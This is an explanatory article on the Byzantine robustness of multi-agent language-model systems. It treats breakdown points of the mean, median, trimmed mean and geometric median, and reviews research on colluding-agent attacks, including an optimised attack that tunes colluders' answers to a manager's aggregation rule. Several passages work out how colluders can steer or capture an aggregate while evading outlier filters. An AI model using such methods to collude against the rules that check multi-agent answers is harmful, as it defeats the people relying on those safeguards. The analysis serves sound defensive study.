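# How many colluding agents can a group of language models tolerate?

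## What does it mean for a group of agents to break down?

A language model agent is a language model that has a role and a task and sends answers or messages to others. Developers often ask several agents the same question and combine their answers, because single models make mistakes and different models do not always make the same ones. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the answers into one output. It can be a majority vote, an average, or another language model that reads all the answers and writes a summary.

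Combining agents' answers protects better against stray errors than against a person who controls several agents and makes them all push the answer in the same direction. A designer will want to know how many agents such a person needs. Two older fields have worked on versions of this problem. Robust statistics studies how many bad measurements an estimate can tolerate, and distributed computing studies how many faulty or hostile computers a network can contain while the rest still agree. Both have exact answers for numbers and simple messages, but their definitions need some adjustment for agents that write prose.

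### Ten agents and a manager

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, built systems in which a manager agent splits a user's task into subtasks and gives each one to a group of ten agents with the same role. In a legal system, one group might summarise cases and assess likely outcomes. Each of the ten agents works alone and returns a written answer. The manager combines the ten answers with its aggregation rule, uses the result as that subtask's solution, and continues until it can write a final solution. The test set held 500 tasks with known solutions, split evenly among education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In the attacks, two of the ten agents in one group belonged to an attacker.

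The other eight are honest agents, which follow the procedure but may still be wrong. A Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing, may send any message, whether through fault or malice. Colluding agents, or colluders, are Byzantine agents controlled by one attacker, who chooses their messages jointly. An attacker can acquire them by supplying agents to a system that accepts them from third parties, by being one of several parties that run the agents, or by breaking into the machine on which an honest agent runs.

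The definition of "Byzantine" varies. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information for any reason, including weak ability. Their test groups each have four strong models, two weak models that follow the protocol, and one adversary, so three of the seven agents are Byzantine. Under a narrower definition that allows honest agents to be wrong, only the adversary is. The narrower definition separates error from attack, which matters because they do different damage. If two honest agents both miss a four-option question and each picks a wrong option at random, they will agree one time in three, while two colluders will agree every time.

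### What the attacker wants and knows

Wang and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the system produces any wrong final solution, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it produces a particular solution the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve and usually worse for the victim.

The attacker always knows everything about the colluders, including their models, instructions and subtasks. Wang and colleagues vary whether the attacker also knows three other things. The first is the honest agents' answers, which the attacker would normally need a compromised communication channel to see. The second is the aggregation rule, which some developers publish for transparency. The third applies when the manager uses a language model to combine the answers, and is which model it uses.

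An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows or guesses the aggregation rule and tailors its messages to it. Wang and colleagues designed such an attack for text. The attacker sets up a private copy of the manager, and a language model writes four candidate sets of malicious answers. The copy combines each set with the honest answers, and another model scores how close the result comes to the attacker's goal and explains what went wrong. The first model then writes four variations of each of the two best sets, and the process continues for 15 rounds. If the attacker doesn't know the honest answers, it uses eight answers from its own agents instead. If it doesn't know the aggregation rule, it guesses one and changes its guess every three rounds. If it doesn't know which model the manager uses, it substitutes three candidate models.

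Secrecy therefore protects the group less than a designer might hope. With all three pieces of knowledge, the attack succeeded on every task in the worst combination of rule and subject area. Two colluders with none of that knowledge still caused a wrong final solution on 61% of the news tasks, and obtained their chosen solution on 49%, against a manager that summarises the ten answers.

### The breakdown point in statistics

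The statistical counterpart of "how many does the attacker need" is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that lets an attacker make the output arbitrary. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for a sequence of estimators, that is, asymptotically, for samples that grow without limit. Groups of agents are small, so the useful version is the one for finite samples that Donoho and Huber gave in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, state it in this form. Let $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the inputs, $T$ the rule that combines them, and $D$ a distance between outputs. Then

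$$\varepsilon^*(T, \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{k : \sup_{\mathbf{y}} D\big(T(\mathbf{x}), T(\mathbf{y})\big) = \infty\Big\},$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ runs over all sets of inputs that differ from $\mathbf{x}$ in at most $k$ places. In words: let the attacker rewrite $k$ of the inputs in any way, and find the smallest $k$ for which the output can move further than any limit one cares to name.

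For the mean, $k$ is 1, because changing one input by $c$ moves the mean by $c/n$, and nothing limits $c$. The breakdown point is therefore $1/n$. An attacker who sees the other inputs can also set the mean to any chosen value. If nine honest agents send numbers that add up to 153 and the attacker wants a mean of 100, the tenth agent sends $10 \times 100 - 153 = 847$. An attacker who can't see the honest inputs can still move the mean far off, but how close it gets to a chosen value depends on how well it guesses the sum of the other nine.

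The median tolerates more corrupted inputs than the mean. With ten inputs, it is the average of the fifth and sixth in order of size. If an attacker controls four inputs and sets them all to a million, the fifth and sixth values are still honest. With five, the attacker controls the sixth value and can make the median as large as it likes. For $n$ inputs, the breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down, which gives 5/10 for ten inputs and 6/11 for eleven. The geometric median, which extends the median to points in several dimensions, also reaches one half. The breakdown point of a trimmed mean lies between those of the mean and the median and rises with the number of values it drops.

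Some authors report the largest fraction of corrupted inputs that a rule survives instead of the smallest fraction that breaks it. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, follows this convention, under which the mean scores 0 and the median of eleven values scores 5/11. The two conventions always differ by one input, which is negligible for a thousand measurements but considerable for ten agents.

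Davies and Gather prove that no translation equivariant rule can withstand an attacker who controls half or more of its inputs. A rule is translation equivariant if shifting every input by some amount shifts the output by the same amount. Their example has six inputs, which are 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three values with a large number $\lambda$ added to each. The attacker may have planted the upper three, or the true values may all be near $\lambda$ and the attacker may have planted the lower three. The six numbers are identical in both cases, so a rule that stays close to the honest values in one case must stay close to the attacker's values in the other. A similar limit applies to any group that divides into two equally large and equally plausible camps, whatever its members exchange, unless the rule has further information about who is honest.

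The median also fails all at once. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), by the same two statisticians, moves 20 values scattered around zero about 200 units to the right, one at a time. After nine moves the median is still about zero, and after the tenth it is about 100.

When the number of colluders is below the breakdown point, the group's result stays bounded, but it can still be wrong. Suppose eight honest agents estimate some quantity as 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 24, and two colluders both answer one million. The mean goes from 17 to about 200,000, while the median only goes from 17 to 19. If the true value is 11, the median was off by 6 before the attack and is off by 8 after it. Most of that error comes from the honest agents' estimates, and the breakdown point doesn't measure it.

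### Answers that cannot go to infinity

Agents often answer with a letter from A to D, a yes or no, or a probability. Such answers are always a finite distance apart, so the condition in Donoho and Huber's formula never holds, even when the attacker controls all ten agents. The MIT lecture notes mention that a statistic whose values stay within a compact set (for numbers, a closed and bounded range) trivially has a breakdown point of 1.

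Statisticians know this loophole, in which cutting off any estimator's output at $-n$ and $n$ produces an estimator that formally never breaks down. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) accepts the mathematics but rejects its use, arguing that one should remember "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition. The paper treats a breakdown point of 1 as a hint that someone has misapplied the concept.

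When agents report probabilities, colluders can control the group's decision even though the average always stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a manager averages the probabilities that ten agents assign to a claim, and acts if the average is above 0.5. If eight honest agents answer 0.9 and two colluders answer 0, the average is 0.72 and the manager still acts. It would take five colluders among the ten to bring the average below 0.5, to 0.45. But if the honest agents answer 0.6, two colluders are enough, because the average is then 0.48. The number of colluders needed therefore depends on how confident the honest agents are, which is not true for the mean or median of unbounded numbers.

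"Arbitrary" therefore needs another meaning, and the debate that followed Davies and Gather's paper produced several. Tyler (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, considers estimates of a direction, where the distance between two outputs has a maximum, and replaces infinity in the formula with that maximum. For multiple-choice answers, where any two different letters are equally far apart, this makes every change of the output a breakdown. Causing such a breakdown when the honest answer was right is the untargeted attack.

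Davies and Gather's rejoinder offers a more flexible definition. One lists the outputs that would count as ruinous, and breakdown can then mean either that the attacker can reach at least one of them or that the attacker can reach all of them. They trace the stricter version to Yves-Laurent Grize's 1978 thesis on rank correlation, a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where breakdown required that bad data could produce both extremes. For agents, the stricter version amounts to the attacker being able to choose the output. The two versions may give very different breakdown points. If it takes two colluders to move a manager from the right answer to a tempting one that is slightly wrong, and five to move it to one that looks absurd, the breakdown point is 0.2 under the first version and 0.5 under the second.

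Davies and Gather themselves doubt that such definitions describe breakdown. They took 20 data points with a rank correlation of −0.332 and moved them one by one. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen. It never collapsed, and each value was reasonable for the data that produced it. This objection has some force for averaged probabilities, which also change gradually, but less where a decision follows, because the output switches from "approve" to "reject" all at once.

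Genton and Lucas (2005), in their *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, define breakdown without using distance. Under their definition, which they proposed in 2003 and revise here, an estimator breaks down when its output no longer carries information about the uncontaminated data. Their motivating case is a time series in which one extreme outlier drives the usual estimate to zero. The estimate is then useless, even though zero is the middle of its permitted range. Davies and Gather reply that an uninformative estimate need not be harmful. If the law made German life insurers assume that every man lives to 75, the assumption would ignore all data but the insurers would cope, whereas assuming 65 would ruin them. Genton and Lucas also concede that their formula, which measures the size of a continuous set of outputs, needs replacing when the possible outputs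 are discrete and finite, as letters are.

Their idea still applies without the formula. If an attacker can force any output it chooses, regardless of what the honest agents send, then the output carries no information about the honest agents. But an output can also carry no information about them when the attacker cannot choose it. For example, if a manager declines to answer whenever it detects a conflict, one colluder can silence it permanently but cannot make it assert anything. For most purposes, "the attacker can choose the output" is the better translation of "arbitrary", with silence as a separate kind of failure.

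### A definition that can be measured

No one can prove, for a manager that is itself a language model, which messages will sway it. One can run attacks and count. The attack success rate is the share of tasks on which the attacker gets the outcome sought. Write $n$ for the number of agents, $b$ for the number of colluders, and $\mathrm{ASR}_a(b)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ with $b$ colluders. For a stated share $s$ of tasks and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks that someone has tried, the measured breakdown point is

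$$\hat\varepsilon_s = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{b : \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}_a(b) \ge s\Big\}.$$

A group of agents breaks down at the smallest fraction of colluders for which the best attack found succeeds on at least a share $s$ of tasks. This fraction means little without the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the value of $s$. For example, Wang and colleagues used news tasks with a summarising manager and an attacker who knew nothing beyond the colluders. With two colluders in ten, the group gave a wrong answer on 61% of tasks and the attacker's own answer on 49%. If $s$ is one half, the group breaks down when any wrong answer counts as a success, but not when the answer must be the attacker's own. There were 100 tasks in each subject area, so one more success would have reversed the second result.

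For untargeted attacks, $s$ must also be higher than the group's error rate with no colluders, or the group counts as broken before anyone attacks it. He suggests a natural level for classifiers, the error rate of random guessing, which would put $s$ at 75% on questions with four options.

A measurement of this kind gives only an upper bound on the true breakdown point, because an untested attack might succeed with fewer colluders. In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues tested on news tasks, an older attack that rewrites the colluders' instructions obtained the chosen answer on 22% of tasks. Their optimised attack obtained it on 62%, with the same two colluders and the same summarising manager. An evaluator who used only the older attack and set $s$ to one half would have wrongly reported that the group withstands two colluders in ten.

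Proofs give lower bounds on the number of colluding agents a group can tolerate. In distributed computing, the fault threshold is the largest number of Byzantine participants for which a protocol's guarantee is proved. Designers usually build in such a threshold as the number of colluders they assume, written $f$, but the actual number $b$ can exceed it.

The colluding fraction also depends on which agents $n$ counts. Each of Wang and colleagues' systems had four groups of ten, so the two colluders were 20% of their group and 5% of all the agents that did the work. The 20% is the relevant figure for the aggregation rule, which takes only ten answers as input. The 5% is closer to the share of agents an attacker must control, if the attacker can place both colluders in the same group.

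The breakdown point can only be measured coarsely in small groups. With ten agents it must be a multiple of 0.1, and with seven it moves in steps of about 14 percentage points. If a group of ten withstands three colluders but fails with four, the result is consistent with a limit of either one third or 0.39 in larger groups.

### Wrong results, no result, and disagreement

A group can also break down by returning no result, rather than a wrong one. Tyler noted that some statistics fail by becoming undefined, and Davies and Gather took this up in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* (2006). For example, if half of a set of arrows point north and half point south, they have no average direction, and no rule that treats the two directions alike can supply one. A tied vote between yes and no has the same problem. Davies and Gather define a breakdown point as the smallest fraction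 of contamination that brings the data to such a state, and show that for directions it is at most one half.

The number of colluders needed to prevent a result often differs from the number needed to dictate one. Suppose that the manager accepts an answer only if at least $q$ of ten agents give it, and that the honest agents all give the right answer. Colluders can block the right answer if fewer than $q$ agents are honest, which takes $11 - q$ colluders. To get their own answer accepted, they need $q$. With $q = 6$, five colluders can block and six can dictate, while with $q = 8$ the numbers are three and eight. Raising $q$ by one therefore means that misleading the group takes one more colluder and blocking it takes one fewer.

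Distributed computing distinguishes these properties as validity, meaning that the agreed result is acceptable, and liveness, meaning that the group finishes with a result. Attack success rates can count failures of both kinds together. For example, Wang and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful when the final solution differs in meaning from the correct one, which would presumably include a refusal to answer.

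Agents can disagree when there is no manager and each draws its own conclusion from the messages it receives. Suppose eight honest agents are split four to four between A and B, and two colluders tell some of them A and the others B. Those told A count six votes for A, and those told B count six for B. All eight have followed the procedure but reached different results. Colluders can also cause a split indirectly. Lee and colleagues have each agent discard the messages it trusts least, but note that this can cut a network into isolated subgroups, which then settle on different or incorrect answers. To prevent this, they place conditions on which agents must be able to communicate with which others.

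## How many colluders can a robust average of numbers withstand?

Agents often return numbers, such as cost estimates, forecasts or scores. If a trusted manager combines these numbers with a fixed formula, we can calculate the breakdown point without running attacks. We can also calculate how far a smaller number of colluders can move the result, which often matters more in practice.

### Three colluders among ten agents

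Suppose ten agents estimate the cost of a project in thousands of dollars. Seven are honest and answer 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 104. The mean and median of these answers are both 100. The other three collude to make the estimate as high as possible.

If each colluder answers one million, the mean of all ten answers is 300,070. The fifth and sixth answers in order of size are now 101 and 102, so the median rises only to 101.5. A trimmed mean with $k = 3$ drops the three highest answers, which are the colluders' lies, and the three lowest, which are the honest answers 96, 98 and 99. It then averages the remaining 100, 101, 102 and 104 to get 101.75.

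The colluders can shift both averages just as far without extreme answers. If all three answer 104, the median is again 101.5 and the trimmed mean is again 101.75. Every answer then lies within the honest range, so a filter for outliers would remove nothing. Three identical answers might arouse suspicion, but 104, 105 and 107 have the same effect. To shift the median alone to 101.5, answers of 102 are enough.

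These moderate lies move the plain mean only to 101.2, less than they move the median or the trimmed mean. Unlike those two rules, the mean fully reflects how low the lowest honest answers are. The robust rules therefore protect against extreme lies but are somewhat more sensitive to moderate ones.

If the colluders answer low instead, they can bring the median down to 98.5 and the trimmed mean down to 98.25. If they know the honest answers, they can also produce any value between the low and high extremes, because both results change continuously as the colluders adjust their numbers. Suppose the user approves the project only if the median is below 101. Three colluders can then determine whether it is approved. If the limit is 110, they cannot affect the decision.

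If two of five scores come from colluders, the median stays within the range of the three reliable scores, but the colluders can still shift it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a system in which five language models score medical answers for harm and the median score is the verdict. It claims that if two of the five are adversarial or unreliable, the verdict equals the median of the other three. That is true if one of the two scores too high and the other too low, but colluders would both err in the same direction. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and both colluders give 1, the verdict is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

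### Where the trimmed mean and the median break

Suppose the attacker also takes over the agent that answered 104, and then the one that answered 102. The group still has ten members. The table shows the results, with large numbers rounded.

| Colluders' answers | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answer 104 | 101.2 | 101.75 | 101.5 |
| Three answer one million | 300,070 | 101.75 | 101.5 |
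| Four answer one million | 400,060 | 250,076 | 101.5 |
| Five answer one million | 500,049 | 500,050 | 500,051 |

The fourth colluder breaks the trimmed mean and the fifth breaks the median. In general, if a trimmed mean drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values and there are at most $k$ colluders, every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest answers, and so does their average. If a kept value were higher than every honest answer, that value and the $k$ values dropped from above it would all have to come from colluders, which would take at least $k + 1$ of them. The same argument applies at the lower end.

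If $k + 1$ colluders all answer $M$, the rule can drop only $k$ of them. The last one stays among the $n - 2k$ values that the rule averages and contributes $M/(n - 2k)$ to the result. Nothing limits $M$, so the breakdown point of the trimmed mean is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{k+1}{n}.$$

The median is the trimmed mean that drops as many values as possible. With ten answers, $k = 4$ leaves the fifth and sixth, and with eleven answers, $k = 5$ leaves the sixth. The largest $k$ that leaves anything to average is $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$. Putting this into the formula gives the median's breakdown point, $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$.

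Beyond the breakdown point, an attacker who knows the honest answers can choose the exact output. Suppose four colluders want the trimmed mean to be 500. The rule keeps the honest answers 100, 101 and 102, which add up to 303, and one colluder's answer. One colluder therefore answers $4 \times 500 - 303 = 1{,}697$, and the other three answer something higher. Five colluders can make the median 500 with one answer of 899 and four higher ones.

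A designer who uses a trimmed mean has to choose $k$ in advance, normally setting it to the assumed number of colluders $f$. If the actual number $b$ is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. The median doesn't require this guess. It also has the smallest worst-case shift of any translation equivariant rule when the honest values come from a symmetric distribution with a single peak, a result that *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) attributes to work by Peter Huber in 1964.

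### Why half is the limit

Translation equivariance is a natural requirement for estimates. It means that shifting every input by the same amount shifts the output by that amount, so the result doesn't depend on where the scale has its zero. No rule with this property can have a higher breakdown point than the median.

The proof works by contradiction. Let $T$ be the rule, $\mathbf{x}$ the inputs and $m = \lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$, which is half of $n$, rounded up. Suppose that an attacker who rewrites $m$ inputs can never move the output by more than some distance $B$. Then take the following steps:

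1. Add a large number $\lambda$ to $m$ of the inputs and call the result $\mathbf{y}$. Since $\mathbf{y}$ differs from $\mathbf{x}$ in $m$ places, $T(\mathbf{y})$ is within $B$ of $T(\mathbf{x})$.
2. Subtract $\lambda$ from every value in $\mathbf{y}$. The result differs from $\mathbf{x}$ only in the other $n - m$ places, which is at most $m$, so its output is also within $B$ of $T(\mathbf{x})$.
3. By translation equivariance, the output in step 2 is $T(\mathbf{y}) - \lambda$. So $T(\mathbf{y})$ is within $B$ of both $T(\mathbf{x})$ and $T(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda$, which is impossible if $\lambda$ is greater than $2B$.

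Davies and Gather point out that this argument works only if one half of the inputs is an exact shifted copy of the other half. If one number in the copy is slightly off, some translation equivariant rule survives that set of inputs. Rousseeuw (2005), in a further *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, replies that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one bad set of inputs is enough. This reply is more relevant to colluding agents, because an attacker who can read the honest answers can copy them exactly, and a designer should not rely on the attacker making a mistake.

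### Several numbers at once

An agent may return a list of numbers, or vector, such as a cost, a duration and a probability of success. The simplest robust rule takes the median of each number separately, but this can produce combinations that make no sense. If three agents divide a budget among three items and each gives the whole budget to a different item, each item receives shares of 0, 0 and 1, so the median allocates nothing to any of them.

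The geometric median takes the points as wholes. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - x_i \rVert.$$

In the budget example, it gives each item a third. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes it for combining the scores of language model judges.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) explains the geometric median in terms of forces. Each agent pulls the result towards its own point with one unit of force, however far away that point is, and the geometric median is where the pulls cancel. With the mean, an agent's pull grows with the distance to its point. A single extreme answer can therefore drag the mean anywhere but has limited influence on the geometric median.

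The breakdown point follows from this picture. Suppose that all honest points lie within a distance $R$ of some centre, and consider a location at a greater distance $D$ from it. Seen from there, all honest points lie in roughly the same direction, so each honest agent pulls towards the centre with a force of at least $\sqrt{1 - R^2/D^2}$. The $b$ colluders can pull away with a combined force of at most $b$. The pulls can only cancel if $(n - b)\sqrt{1 - R^2/D^2} \le b$, and solving for $D$ gives

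$$D \le \frac{n-b}{\sqrt{n(n-2b)}}\, R.$$

For ten agents, the result can be at most $1.11R$ from the centre with three colluders and at most $1.34R$ with four. With five, the denominator is zero and there is no limit. The breakdown point is therefore $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, as for the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw with the earlier result that no minority of colluders can move the geometric median arbitrarily far.

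There is an exception when $n$ is even. Shin and Oh (2025), in *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces*, show that the exact breakdown point can then depend on how the rule breaks ties. When all the points lie on one line, several locations may tie for the smallest total distance. If five honest agents answer 96, 98, 99, 100 and 101 and five colluders answer one million, every number from 101 to one million minimises the total. A rule that picks the minimiser nearest to zero returns 101 and only breaks down with six colluders. This does not contradict the limit of one half, because a rule that favours zero is not translation equivariant. The extra protection also helps little, because if the five colluders answer minus one million, the same rule returns 0, which is bounded but useless as an estimate of a cost near 100.

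The geometric median also depends on the units of measurement. If one entry of each vector is a cost and the manager converts it from dollars to cents, differences in cost will dominate the distances and the median will move. Statisticians call a rule affine equivariant if its result doesn't depend on such choices, including any way of mixing the entries with one another. Rousseeuw proves a limit on the breakdown point of these rules. If the inputs have $d$ entries each, with $d$ at least two, and no more than $d$ inputs lie on any one flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), the breakdown point is at most $\lfloor (n - d + 1)/2 \rfloor / n$. The only exceptions are rules that sometimes return a point outside the cloud of inputs or arbitrarily close to its edge. For ten agents that return four numbers each, the limit is 3/10, so a rule subject to it can withstand at most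 two colluders instead of four. A manager can avoid this loss by fixing the units before the agents answer.

### When colluders capture the geometric median

Below the breakdown point, colluders can still make the geometric median land exactly on a point of their choice, provided that it isn't too far away. Suppose that all $b$ colluders send the same point $y$, and that no honest agent does. Moving the result away from $y$ by a tiny distance $\epsilon$ adds $b\epsilon$ to the total distance from the colluders. It reduces the total distance from the honest agents by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of their combined pull. The colluders therefore capture the geometric median when

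$$\left\lVert \sum_{i \text{ honest}} \frac{x_i - y}{\lVert x_i - y \rVert} \right\rVert \le b.$$

Each term in the sum is a unit vector pointing from $y$ to an honest agent's point. Vardi and Zhang prove a general version of this condition in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* and use it to calculate how many copies of a point one must add to make it the geometric median. Checking small movements is enough because the total distance is a convex function, so if no point near $y$ has a smaller total distance, no point anywhere does.

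Colluders gain nothing by sending different points. Wherever the geometric median ends up, the honest pull there has length at most $b$, because the colluders have to balance it. By the capture condition, they could have put the median there by all sending that point.

The honest pull is weak near the middle of the honest points, where the individual pulls largely cancel. How far out the colluders can go depends on how scattered the honest points are. Suppose that the honest points all lie at a distance $r$ from their average, and that the colluders choose a point at a distance $s$ from that average, in a direction perpendicular to all the honest deviations. The distance from the colluders' point to each honest point is then $\sqrt{r^2 + s^2}$. The sideways parts of the honest pulls cancel, and each honest agent pulls back towards the average with a force of $s/\sqrt{r^2 + s^2}$. Capture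 requires $(n - b)s/\sqrt{r^2 + s^2} \le b$, which gives

$$s \le \frac{b}{\sqrt{n(n-2b)}}\, r.$$

For ten agents, the largest distance is $0.11r$ with one colluder, $0.26r$ with two, $0.47r$ with three and $0.89r$ with four.

These figures are approximate for real groups, because honest points will not all be equally far from their average. The assumption about direction is easier to satisfy, because seven points span at most six dimensions around their average, so a perpendicular direction always exists when the vectors have seven or more entries. In hundreds of dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular. Other directions may let the colluders go further, up to the limits of $1.11r$ and $1.34r$ derived above.

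Three colluders placed $0.47r$ from the honest average are closer to it than any honest agent is. They are also about $1.1r$ from each honest agent, while the honest agents are typically about $1.5r$ from one another. A filter that removes the points furthest from the rest would remove honest agents first, and Krum, which selects an input with close neighbours, would select a colluder. This attack would move the mean by only $0.14r$, so the robust rule again does worse than the mean against moderate lies.

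El-Mhamdi and colleagues studied which results a single strategic participant can reach in a large group. The reachable region is close to an ellipsoid. When the other participants' points lie almost on a line, the region is very flat and extends furthest along that line. Colluders can therefore move the result most on the questions that most divide the honest agents.

### Error grows before breakdown

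The breakdown point doesn't describe how large the error becomes as colluders are added. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure that does. They developed it for machine learning spread over many computers, but the definition applies to any vectors. For $f < n/2$, a rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if for all inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

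$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the inputs in $S$. If $S$ is the set of honest agents, the left side is the squared distance between the result and the honest average, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest inputs. The inequality has to hold for every possible $S$ because the rule doesn't know which agents are honest. A small $\kappa$ means that colluders can do little damage relative to the disagreement among honest agents.

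For the geometric median, Allouah and colleagues prove the bound

$$\kappa = 4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2.$$

The proof compares the agents' total distance to the geometric median with their total distance to the honest average. Let $D$ be the distance between these two points. The geometric median is closer than the honest average to each of the $f$ colluders by at most $D$. It is further from each honest agent by at least $D$ minus twice that agent's distance from the honest average. Because the geometric median minimises the total distance, the decrease in distance to the colluders must at least equal the increase in distance to the honest agents. This gives $(n - 2f)D \le 2\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert$, summed over the honest agents, and squaring leads to the bound.

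The same value applies to the ordinary median and to the median taken entry by entry. For a trimmed mean with $k = f$, the proved value is $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$. Allouah and colleagues also show that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For ten agents, the values are as follows.

| Assumed colluders f | Median and geometric median | Trimmed mean, k = f | Lowest possible for any rule |
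|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 7.9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 |

Since $\kappa$ refers to squared distances, its square root gives the distances. The geometric median may be up to 2.7 standard deviations from the honest average with two colluders, 3.5 with three and 6 with four. This limit more than doubles between two colluders and four, although the breakdown point is five. The guarantee weakens because $n - 2f$, the number by which honest agents outnumber colluders, falls from 6 to 4 to 2. The same term is in the denominators of the two distance formulas for the geometric median above. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, obtained the same factor, $2(n-f)/(n-2f)$, in an earlier analysis of the geometric median.

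These are upper bounds, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the running example, the honest answers have a variance of 6, so the bound on the median's error with three colluders is $\sqrt{12.25 \times 6} \approx 8.6$. The median actually shifted by 1.5. The simpler argument that the median must lie within the honest range gives a tighter bound here, of 4.

Some error is unavoidable, however. Suppose that seven of ten agents answer 0 and three answer 1. If the three are colluders, the honest agents all answered 0 and the result should be 0. But the colluders could be three of the seven that answered 0. The honest answers would then be four zeros and three ones, which average 0.43. A rule that returns 0 is right in the first case but off by 0.43 in the second, which is 0.87 standard deviations of the honest answers. Allouah and colleagues use this example to prove the lower limit in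 the table.

The median can do much worse than this limit when honest agents are evenly divided. Suppose five honest agents answer −1, five answer 1, and a single colluder answers 1. The median becomes 1, which is one standard deviation from the honest average of 0. A trimmed mean with $k = 1$ moves only to 0.11. The trimmed mean is therefore better if the designer can be confident that there are very few colluders, and the median is better if not.

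Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing as a remedy. The manager replaces each input with the average of the $n - f$ inputs closest to it, including itself, before applying the rule. In the divided group with one colluder, each −1 becomes 0, because its ten nearest inputs are five ones and five minus ones. Each 1 becomes 0.2, because its ten nearest are six ones and four minus ones. The median of the mixed values is 0.2 instead of 1. Mixing reduces the error when colluders are few, but it doesn't raise the breakdown point, which is still limited to one half.

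In a large group, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all agents collude and answer high, the median falls at the $0.5/(1 - \varepsilon)$ quantile of the honest answers. With 10% colluders, this is the 56th percentile. With 30% it is the 71st, with 40% the 83rd, and with 49% the 98th. If the honest answers follow a normal distribution, the median shifts by 0.14, 0.57, 0.97 and 2.1 standard deviations, respectively. Adding agents does not help if the colluding fraction stays the same. More honest agents make the honest percentiles more precise, but the attacker still chooses which percentile becomes the result.

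A manager that later learns which answers were right can do better than a fixed robust rule. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) tests a method that weights each agent's reported probability by how much that agent improves the group's accuracy. When some agents were adversarial, this method missed substantially fewer real events than the robust rules did. However, Wang's main experiments use five conventional classifiers instead of language models.

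Without such feedback, robust rules guarantee accuracy only relative to the spread of the honest answers, which can be large. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), auditors with different data estimate how much more often a system gives a positive result to one group of people than to another. The honest auditors' estimates vary so widely that their median differs from the true overall figure even when nobody is lying. The paper also tests trimmed means that drop between 10% and 40% of the values from each end. On one comparison, adversaries fooled the trimmed mean in 47% of runs, even with the best trimming fraction for each case, which an auditor couldn't have known. On another task, with no adversaries, heavier trimming raised the share of unfair systems that passed as fair from 20% to 35%.

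## What did attacks on federated learning show about staying below the threshold?

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. A server sends out the current model, and each client uses its own data to work out how the model's parameters should change. The server combines these proposals, usually by averaging them, updates the model and starts another round. Each proposal is a vector, the gradient, with one entry for every parameter. Even a small network that reads handwritten digits has about 80,000 parameters.

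The server does the same job as a manager that combines agents' numbers. Starting in 2017, researchers proposed robust rules for this job, with proven fault thresholds. Others soon found attacks that ruin the model with far fewer colluders than those thresholds allow.

### Krum and the coordinate-wise rules

One lying client can set a plain average of the clients' vectors to any value, just as one lying agent can with an average of numbers. The server could instead pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that two colluders can defeat this rule. One sends a vector very far from the rest, which pulls the average of all the vectors towards it, and the other sends that average. The server picks the average because it minimises the total squared distance.

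Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant vectors:

1. For each vector, find the $n - f - 2$ other vectors closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
3. Return the vector with the lowest score.

Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, which ensures that every vector has at least one honest vector among its neighbours. With ten clients, it therefore tolerates at most three colluders, one fewer than the median does.

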